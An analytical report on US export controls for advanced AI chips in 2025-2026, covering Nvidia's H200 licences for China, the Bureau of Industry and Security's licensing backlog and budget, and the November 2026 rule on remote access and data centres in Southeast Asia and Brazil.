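Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Beijing was wary of the American arrangement, wanted to promote its own technology, and approved few purchases. The duty made each chip more expensive. The inspection meant that every H200 would pass through American hands, which is unlikely to have reassured a government whose regulator had accused Nvidia of security flaws a few months earlier. Some of Beijing's reluctance was therefore a reaction to Washington's terms. But China's policy of technological self-reliance is older than these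 terms, and Beijing had discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, when no inspection was involved.

Nvidia's H200 sales in China rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, from less than 1% in the quarter before. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May for Nvidia and AMD together. A 25% duty on the full $2.4 billion would have raised about $600 million.

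Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had ended all H200 shipments to China, including those with licences. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive the week before over a relationship with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation for possibly smuggling Nvidia chips to China. He was back by 26 November, according to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (Bonifacic, 2026). BIS had also announced its new rule on overseas data centres the day before Kress spoke. Any of this, or weak demand, could have influenced the decision.

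The halt was Nvidia's choice, since BIS had not announced that it was withdrawing the licences. A Chinese company with an approved order could do nothing about it in Washington, because BIS had already given permission.

### Did the review catch real risks?

The review arguably worked, since BIS approved a quarter of the chips that suppliers wanted to sell and State's pressure in February seems to have produced stricter terms. Commerce, quoted in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, stresses that applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements before they could receive case-by-case review.

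A ceiling on volume addresses one real risk, the total computing power that China gains, but it does little to prevent misuse of the chips that BIS approves. A buyer could build a very large cluster for training AI models with 75,000 chips, and the army's laboratories would need only a small fraction of that.

The evidence about the buyers suggests a weaker review. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts whether Commerce "conducted any serious national security review", according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. He notes that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list.

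That percentage is correct today, but officials were working from a shorter list at the time. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, after the period that the records cover. Of the four companies, only Tencent was already listed, and its 150,000 chips were 17% of the total. Commerce did have some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had briefly listed them in February before withdrawing that version. The list does not itself forbid exports. But the January rule excludes military users, and a reviewer who approves Tencent's whole order should be able to explain why the Pentagon's judgement did not apply.

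The companies that install the servers could divert some of the chips, because they handle them before the recipient does. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix and Aivres as possible installers. New York Times reporters found the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix empty, and the people they met there had never heard of either firm. Aivres is a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese company. The January rule bars companies on the Entity List from taking part in a sale, but most of its certifications concern the supplier, the final recipient and remote users.

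The newspaper published these findings in September and October 2026, months after the approvals, but officials did not need to wait for them. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on a conservative website that is very critical of Nvidia, reports that officials can carry out a pre-licence check on the parties to a sale, and that BIS had warned exporters in May 2025 about empty offices and companies with little presence online. What BIS approved is less clear. Dhar reports that the committee drew attention to approvals involving these firms, but Mast spoke only of what it would mean "if" Commerce had granted them.

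Applicants gave officials little help in finding such problems, as every Nvidia and AMD application described the risk of diversion as low. One was Nvidia's 6 April request to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, which Dhar describes as part of a network of Chinese companies tied to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. According to RedState, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal no-sale list ten months earlier. Nvidia's spokesperson told Dhar that the company never shipped an H200 to Lettall and would not do so.

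A Commerce spokesperson answered that several agencies deliberate over licensing decisions. The departments' recommendations would show whether State or Defense objected to Tencent or the installers and was overruled, or whether nobody raised the question.

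## Slow processing of routine applications, including those for allies, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, many licence applications for goods like aircraft parts, sensors and rifles also took longer to process, including some for customers in Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. Most applications to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are for goods like these, and they do not get the attention from cabinet secretaries that the H200 licences did. BIS had announced no general pause, and its officials denied that there was one.

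### How a queue can act as a pause

If a licensing office stops deciding applications for a few weeks, exporters keep filing and a backlog builds up. The office can then reduce the backlog only by deciding applications faster than they arrive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. That is about 152 a day over 250 working days. If BIS received applications at that rate, could decide 10% more, and stopped for 30 working days, roughly the length of the autumn 2025 government shutdown, about 4,560 applications would be waiting when it reopened. Staff could reduce the backlog by about 15 a day while keeping up with new applications, so clearing it would take 300 working days, or more than 14 months.

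The time needed to clear the backlog is the length of the stop divided by the office's spare capacity, measured as a share of new applications. The number of applications does not affect this time, because a busier office would have a larger backlog and proportionally more spare capacity.

| Spare capacity | Working days to clear a 30-day stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | 150 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 5% | 600 |
| None | Never clears |

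The 10% spare capacity is an assumption, because BIS does not publish how many applications its staff could decide. The nearest official guide is the 41,446 applications it processed in the 2021 fiscal year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. That is 9% more than in 2023, and with 9% spare capacity the office would need about 325 working days.

A licensing pause can delay exporters long after it ends. Suppose that 150 working days (about seven months) after the office reopens, an American company applies to send an aircraft part to Japan. If staff take applications in order, about 2,280 older ones are still ahead of it, and the company waits nearly three weeks before anyone opens its file. The 2023 firearms pause exempted Japan by name, but a backlog delays applications for allies too unless officials take some out of turn.

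### What the official figures show

| Period | Applications processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 days |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 days |
| 2022 | No figure here | About 40 days |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | No annual report | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

The 2020 figures come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise*, and the last two rows from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS had not produced a report for 2024 when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for it in July 2026.

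Most of the slowdown came before the second Trump administration. The average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025. Warren's letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, compares only the first and last figures, which makes current officials look responsible for a rise that they largely inherited.

The firearms pause probably accounts for some of the increase in 2024. BIS processed 6,107 firearms applications in fiscal 2023. At that rate, exporters would have filed about 3,100 during the 186-day pause. Holding all of them for an extra three months on average would have added only seven or eight days to the 2024 average. New controls on Russia and China are a more likely cause of the rest. Applications for China already took about 77 days in 2022, compared with about 40 for all cases, according to testimony by Alan Estevez, then head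 of BIS, quoted in the South China Morning Post.

The published average counts only the applications that BIS has processed, so it can stay low while hard cases wait indefinitely, then rise when staff finally decide them. Suppose an office receives 100 applications, decides 90 of them after 50 days each, and leaves the other ten open for a year. It reports an average of 50 days. If it then decided the last ten, the average would rise to about 82 days. BIS also counts an application that it returns without a ruling as processed, although the exporter may have to file again.

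BIS does not publish the number of undecided applications. To get it, Warren asked for the numbers of applications received and processed, with a deadline of 12 August 2026.

TTNews, citing unnamed insiders, reported that the number of licences processed fell by about 25% in 2025, while applications fell by 15%. If BIS kept pace with new applications in 2024, a rough estimate is that it processed 40,700 that year and received 34,600 in 2025. The number of undecided applications would then have grown by about 4,100 during 2025. If processing fell by only 20% to the same 2025 total, the increase would be about 1,900.

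BIS can have thousands of applications open even when it is keeping up with new ones. In fiscal 2023, about 4,000 were open on a typical day, estimated by multiplying the number that arrived each day by the average number of days each took. *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story published in Malay Mail, described thousands of applications "in limbo" in August 2025, and that number alone would not show an unusual backlog. A US official quoted in the story said the backlog was the longest in more than three decades, but BIS has published nothing that would confirm or refute this.

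### The 76-day figure and the orders from allies

Export licences for older chips and cutting-edge circuits going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the 2023 level, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). The SIA collected the data from members including Intel, AMD and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, and the figure first appeared in a Bloomberg investigation that TTNews republished. Several reports in April 2026 described it as the average wait for AI chip licences, but it is a poor measure of that wait because most buyers in these three countries can receive AI chips without a licence.

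The claim that the wait had doubled is also weakly supported, because Bloomberg compared the SIA's 76 days with the fiscal 2023 average of 38 days for all applications. Nobody has published the SIA members' average for 2023, and the average for all applications had already reached 60 days in 2024. The February 2025 freeze also fell within the six months that the SIA measured. The data show that chip companies waited a long time to supply friendly countries, but it is uncertain how much longer they waited than before.

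A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips sold to allies need an export licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. Military goods are a larger category of licensed sales to allies. BIS licenses the less sensitive military items it took over from the State Department, known as the 600 series, which include aircraft parts and military electronics. Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom were among the largest destinations for these items by value in fiscal 2023, and exporters used a BIS licence for about 46% of the shipments.

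In that year BIS processed 12,328 applications for 600-series items, approving 92% and refusing 0.3%. With firearms and spacecraft parts, the total was 19,105, or half of all applications. A typical application is thus a request to send a military aircraft part to a friendly country. The delays for Canada are harder to explain than those for Japan, because the EAR waive many licence requirements for Canada that apply to other allies. Neither the SIA data nor BIS's reports break down the delays by country.

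The delays also affected buyers outside China and closely allied countries. Jim Anzalone, a trade consultant in Florida, told Reuters that licences to export sensors, radar and sonar to Latin America were late, according to Malay Mail.

### Two surveys of exporters

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed its members in July 2026 about how long their export licence applications had been pending, what the delays had cost them, and whether other suppliers sold comparable goods. Thirty-one companies responded, mostly in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

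Long review times were the most common complaint, made by 95% of companies. Two thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said comparable applications had taken one to three months before 2025.

The most widely quoted result is that 82% of the companies that answered had pending applications for items with comparable alternatives from suppliers outside the United States. That figure is made up of 9% that named a Chinese supplier, 9% that named a supplier from another country, and 64% that named both. The question was whether an alternative existed, so the result does not establish that another supplier could fill the particular order or had done so. The council asked separately about lost sales, and 73% said they had lost some to Chinese competitors and 55% to competitors elsewhere.

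These percentages probably rest on very few answers. They and the 36% who reported losses of at least tens of millions of dollars all equal whole numbers of elevenths after rounding, which suggests that 11 companies answered these questions. The 82% would then be nine companies. Zheng also concludes from the result that "most pending export licenses" are for items available elsewhere, but the survey counted companies, and one company may have hundreds of applications.

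The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran a similar survey between January and March 2026. Its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, is also based on 31 usable responses, two thirds from semiconductor companies. Of those who answered, 56% said their average review took more than 180 days, and only 22% said it stayed within the 90-day limit. Companies for which China was a main market reported a median of 210 days. The other companies reported a median of 135 days, but there were only seven of them. Several respondents said applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while staff waited for instructions from the bureau's leaders.

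Respondents to both surveys have an interest in faster licences, and companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer. CSIS acknowledges this and adds that it could not check any of the answers. Kate Koren, who co-wrote the CSIS report, left BIS in January 2026, just as the survey began, so she has inside knowledge and possibly a grievance. Some of the claimed costs also look too large. One company told CSIS that $6.5 billion of its exports were delayed, but all exports under BIS licences in fiscal 2023 totalled $8.5 billion. CSIS treats the company's figure as an outlier.

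The surveys and the official average can still both be right, because they cover different applications. The official average covers tens of thousands of cases that BIS has decided, half of them probably for military parts and firearms. The surveys covered large technology companies with difficult applications, many of which BIS had not decided. An exporter of aircraft parts to Japan can expect a processing time closer to the official average, while an exporter of chip-making equipment to China can expect one closer to the survey results.

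The companies' accounts of how they got information are harder to attribute to bias. Only 8% of the CSIS respondents called BIS very responsive. Several respondents had hired law firms with personal connections to officials to learn an application's status, an expense smaller exporters may be unable to afford. When chip companies complained to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, he told them to call him to get a licence approved, according to TTNews.

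### Explanations for the delays

Staff departures are the best-quantified explanation for the delays. BIS had 101 fewer employees in April 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to Office of Personnel Management data cited by TTNews. This is the net fall for the whole bureau over that period, though some reports describe it as staff turnover in 2025. Bloomberg used LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews to count departures from Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and decides applications. It found that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences.

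The unit was stretched before they left. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that the unit had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications processed each year rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. Applications per position rose from about 114 to 174. BIS had no long-term workforce plan, having last made one in 2016.

GAO also found that the way departments share information causes delays. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few staff at the Defense and Energy Departments can access. Some reviewers told GAO that they had recommended refusing an application only to start the dispute procedure, in which BIS shares more of its information. This wastes time, but it cannot account for much of the slowdown, because fewer than 2% of applications reached the Operating Committee in fiscal 2023.

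Many current and former officials blame the delays on decisions by senior leaders. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and he has a computer system for doing so. Lutnick also often demands the final word. NPR's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026) cites one current and two former employees who said that Kessler screens every application because he fears making a wrong decision.

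BIS processed about 122 applications per working day in 2025. Spending five minutes on each would take Kessler ten hours a day, so he probably glances at most of them or lets them wait. Earlier under secretaries rarely looked at individual applications. Four former Commerce officials gave CBS News a similar account of Lutnick's department in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, though they mainly described stalled action against smugglers. All of these people spoke anonymously, and some may have left on bad terms.

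Koren told NPR that the bureau's leaders were unsure whether to put security or sales first, especially after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in October 2025. This uncertainty fits the reports of China applications stuck at final approval. It cannot explain the delays of early 2025, or the delays on goods going to Canada and Japan, where security and sales conflict much less.

BIS responded that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average, despite a 43-day government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025. The person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that companies had filed 15% fewer applications. The person denied that closer supervision had caused a backlog and described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they worked. The Commerce Department also says that it no longer rubber-stamps applications that raise serious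 security questions.

The shutdown is a strong explanation for the growth in the backlog at the end of 2025. If BIS decided nothing for 30 working days while exporters filed 138 applications a day, about 4,100 would have piled up, equal to the whole estimated increase for the year. Some work continued, so the true number is lower. The shutdown does not explain the SIA's 76-day figure or the Reuters report, because both concern earlier months.

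The fall in applications is weaker support for the administration. Fewer applications would explain fewer decisions, but they should also have shortened the wait, because the same staff would have had less work. If processing fell by more than applications did, the office had become slower or was holding cases back. Exporters may also have filed fewer applications because they had given up on getting an answer. Several companies told CSIS that they no longer pursue certain sales because licensing times are so unpredictable.

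The number of refusals would make it easy to test the argument about rubber-stamping, but the 2025 BIS report gives only the total number of applications and the average processing time. In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of applications, returned 13% and refused 2%. The drop in licences for companies on the Entity List suggests a stricter policy towards them, but it does not explain why a chip maker would have to wait 76 days to supply an ally.

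### The budget for 2027

Licensing was short of money before the present backlog. An official said in Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024) that the bureau's inflation-adjusted budget for its core export control work had been flat since 2010. GAO calculated that the bureau's total budget rose by 52% after inflation between 2013 and 2024, but most of the new positions went to enforcement and a new office that examines foreign technology in American supply chains.

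In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from the Bureau of Industry and Security, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the committee's senior Democrat challenged the decision. A few months later the administration asked Congress for a large increase, to $303 million, with 226 new positions to expand enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress provided $235 million.

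BIS asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026 (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*). Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit would grow from $122 million to $301 million, taking 83% of the increase, and from 299 positions to 669. Export Administration would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement, partly by making "licensing determinations". These are findings on whether a past shipment needed a licence, which prosecutors use as evidence, so the new staff would do little to reduce the queue of applications. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* also questions whether the money would speed up applications.

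There is a case for these priorities. Smugglers do not apply for licences, so faster licensing would not stop them, and Kessler says his agents have more leads than they can follow. Lutnick told Congress that each agent brings in fines worth three to ten times what the agent costs. But a larger enforcement unit does not help a company that obeys the rules and still waits months for permission. CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers and letting career staff decide routine cases, and the second change would cost almost nothing.

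The Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, proposes $414.2 million for BIS, which is 76% above the 2026 level and $36 million below the request. The committee printed the bill as a draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Late that month the parties had still not agreed on total spending for the year, and the White House was sending Congress its requests for another stopgap bill, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A stopgap normally keeps an agency's funding near its previous level, which would delay most of the new hiring.

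The number of applications may rise. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires licences for AI chips going to five more countries. The return of the Affiliates Rule in January 2027 would add more applications, and 85% of the companies in the US-China Business Council's survey expected it to have a moderate or severe effect on their business.

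Even a short second shutdown would cause long delays. At 10% spare capacity, clearing the backlog from each week of closure would take 50 working days, and spare capacity may be smaller after the departures of 2025.

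## Licences for data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil: the rule of November 2026 and Nvidia's halted orders

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This added to the workload of its slow licensing office. A week later newspapers reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to all of these countries except Brazil.

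The requirement is part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, tightens the checks that foundries make on chip designers, and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

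### Renting chips instead of buying them

After October 2022, Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could pay someone outside China to run their work on such chips. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

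Demand for AI chips moved to countries where the rules allowed sales. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to a Financial Times story republished by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (*Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). Not all of that revenue came from chips sent to Singapore, because the subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China.

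### Eighteen months without a replacement rule

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said a new regime would follow. Commerce drafted a rule that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026. In May BIS issued guidance on its existing controls. Beijing criticised the guidance, but Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw it as a clarification. Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries already needed licences to buy the chips.

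Press reports claimed that Commerce had also delayed restrictions after officials had approved them, which the department disputes. The press release for the November rule gives the claim some indirect support. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency describes its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale regards this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). (The press release and the rule use "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as a recent executive order requires.)

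Doubt about BIS's legal authority may also have slowed the work. BIS had advocated passing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed them. Congress has not passed the bill. Officials had also told the public twice that renting out computing was not an export, so they had reason to hesitate before regulating it without a new law.

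A draft export restriction can stall just as a licence application can, and it has no deadline comparable to even the weak 90-day limit on applications. A stalled application holds up shipments, whereas suppliers could keep shipping to Southeast Asia without a licence for as long as the draft rule was unfinished.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Accusers of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and former major Nvidia customer, say it bought Nvidia chips and rerouted them to China, and authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating it, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Singaporean inquiry concerns possible false declarations in server transactions, which is narrower than whether the chips reached China.

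Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said at a conference in November 2026 that Singapore began investigating on its own in February 2025 (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). Around June, she said, it learned that BIS was also interested in Megaspeed, because BIS wanted to carry out post-shipment checks, which verify that delivered goods are where they should be. Singapore then asked for help in tracing the servers. Teo said Supermicro, the American server maker that investigators believe was involved in the transactions, had provided very little information.

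Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help with a diversion case despite repeated requests. Teo declined to speculate about why, and said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Although Singapore's investigators had sought American help, BIS later cited the risk of diversion when it restricted sales to the country.

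BIS had been interested in Megaspeed for about 17 months when it released the rule, roughly a week after the company became front-page news. The news coverage may explain when BIS released the rule, but it cannot explain the contents of a 132-page document. A few days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce push back against its critics.

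The US government also put several Megaspeed affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The additions included two Malaysian companies, MSFusion and Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix.

### The licence requirement for five countries

The new requirement applies to the chips and the servers that contain them, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It also covers transfers within a country, so one Indonesian company needs a licence to sell its H100s to another.

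BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers the effect on American security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre with faultless records in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could therefore lose an order because of weaknesses in Malaysian law. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said AI servers were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

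BIS lists further penalties for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule: import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. Commerce can also add to the five countries.

The main exception is for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must report each month's sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month, listing the parties, their parent companies, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

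The exception does not cover companies from allied countries. A Japanese company can install H100s in Osaka without a licence but needs one for its data centre in Johor, where an American competitor does not. Unlike the firearms pause of 2023, which exempted buyers in friendly countries, this requirement exempts buyers with American owners.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under the worldwide part of the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale points out that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies.

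The limit is on "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. At 15,840 TPP each, 757 H100s are just under the limit (11,990,880) and 758 are just over it (12,006,720). AI servers commonly hold eight such chips, so a data centre could rent up to 94 full servers to Chinese companies without crossing the limit. If it uses Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, it crosses the limit at 334 chips. Faster chips will keep lowering that number unless BIS raises the limit.

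This limit is low for current AI development, at about 1% of the 75,000 chips that BIS seems to have allowed each large Chinese buyer to order from each supplier. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for low-volume orders would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, according to WilmerHale, although it counted chips shipped and the new limit counts computing power that Chinese companies can use.

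BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as one system. For example, an operator might rent Chinese customers 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site would provide 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the operator ran the two as one system, the total would be 15.8 million and the licence requirement would apply. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

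Suppliers must also consider companies that get access to the chips through an intermediary, such as a company in Beijing whose models are trained by a Singaporean start-up that rents chips from the data centre. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping.

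BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. A Chinese-owned video app can rent any number of chips in Malaysia to choose which clips to show next, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, so the exception no longer applies if the same chips also train a model that generates text or video.

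The table shows how the two requirements combine for a company that wants new H100s.

| Data centre | Rents over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies? | Licence for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Johor | No | Not needed, but the supplier reports monthly |
| American-owned, in Johor | Yes | Needed |
| Malaysian- or Japanese-owned, in Johor | No | Needed |
| Malaysian- or Japanese-owned, in Johor | Yes | Needed, under both requirements |
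| Japanese-owned, in Osaka | No | Not needed |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka | Yes | Needed |

Oddly, the rule can be stricter on chips that Chinese companies install abroad than on chips they rent there. An application to install chips in ByteDance's own Malaysian data centre still faces a presumption of denial, while an application to supply a Malaysian company that rents 758 H100s to ByteDance gets case-by-case review.

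### Chips already installed and the 90-day deadline

The rule also applies to data centres that bought their chips legally. If an operator in Thailand starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies in 2027, BIS will treat the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Thailand that requires a licence. This is true even if the operator had no part in importing them.

The legal theory is open to challenge because an ordinary transfer moves goods from one party to another, while here the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. WilmerHale doubts whether the 2018 Act gives BIS the power to impose every part of the rule. That is one of the few arguments a company can still take to court, and a data centre with no other business before BIS would risk less than Nvidia by suing.

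Data centres that were already renting significant amounts of computing to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If BIS took the full 90 days to review an application, it would decide on the last day even if it had registered the application the day the rule took effect. At the 2025 average of 62 days, BIS would have to register an application by 17 December to decide it in time. An operator that applied in January could miss the deadline because of a licence hold.

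It is also unclear what such a licence would authorise, since the chips have already arrived. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift for the operator.

Applying for a licence may also draw attention to an operator's past. BIS claims that its rules have required a licence since 2023 for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company. It reads this to include chips in a foreign data centre where the Chinese company is the only remote user or takes more than half of the computing, and it says companies that broke the requirement should disclose it voluntarily. An operator with one large Chinese tenant could therefore hardly apply without describing an arrangement that BIS now regards as a past violation. The National Law Review's article mocks the idea that the prohibition had been there all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about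 earlier data centres contestable.

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, along with the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its control on model weights and the related exceptions.

It kept an older and more powerful provision, the Advanced Computing Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chips because they are produced with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan remains subject to the EAR when a Malaysian factory builds it into a server. Without that provision, BIS could not control the server's sale from Malaysia to Indonesia if no American company took part.

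The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips most countries could receive and given close allies an advantage. The November rule sets no national quotas and affects most countries only if a data centre there sells a lot of computing to Chinese companies. But for the five named countries it is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule in one respect, because even a small order by a local buyer needs a licence.

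### Nvidia stops the servers

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to three unnamed people, Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, had told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters repeated the report without confirming it (Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*). Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the next day that he could not confirm it either, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026).

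The sources did not know whether the halt was temporary, but said Nvidia and its partners were trying to work out how to comply with the new controls. An executive at a cloud provider complained, "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution." The executive said the 90 days were already running and nobody knew how to apply for the licence.

That complaint, like much of the press coverage, mixes up two requirements. The 90 days apply to data centres that already serve Chinese companies, and for them the confusion is real, because it is unclear what the licence would cover. A supplier that wants to deliver new servers to a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers does not get the 90 days. It has needed a licence since 19 November, except for goods already on their way, which could still arrive within 30 days. It can file the same kind of application that exporters to Saudi Arabia have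 filed since 2023.

Much of the halt was therefore not Nvidia's choice, since its partners could not lawfully ship to most local buyers without a licence. Nvidia and its partners could choose whether to apply for licences promptly and whether to keep supplying the four countries' American-owned data centres, which need no licence. The Rakyat Post describes American-owned operators as exempt and independent ones as stuck, though the Financial Times report does not mention an exemption. If suppliers have not applied for licences, this is still a shipment halt and not a licence hold.

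The reports do not explain why Brazil was left out, although it is subject to the same licence requirement. Nvidia may have had few servers waiting to go there. Brazil is also absent from the usual accounts of Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which focus on the four Southeast Asian countries.

In one project, the effects quickly spread beyond the servers to financing. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to supply computing power to ByteDance. After the rule appeared, some of the project's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. BIS meant to restrict this kind of arrangement, but Aolani had planned it when most lawyers thought it was legal.

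### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has approved about RM385.7 billion of investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021, according to The Rakyat Post, or nearly US$100 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), which also reports that projects relying on demand from Chinese companies are at risk.

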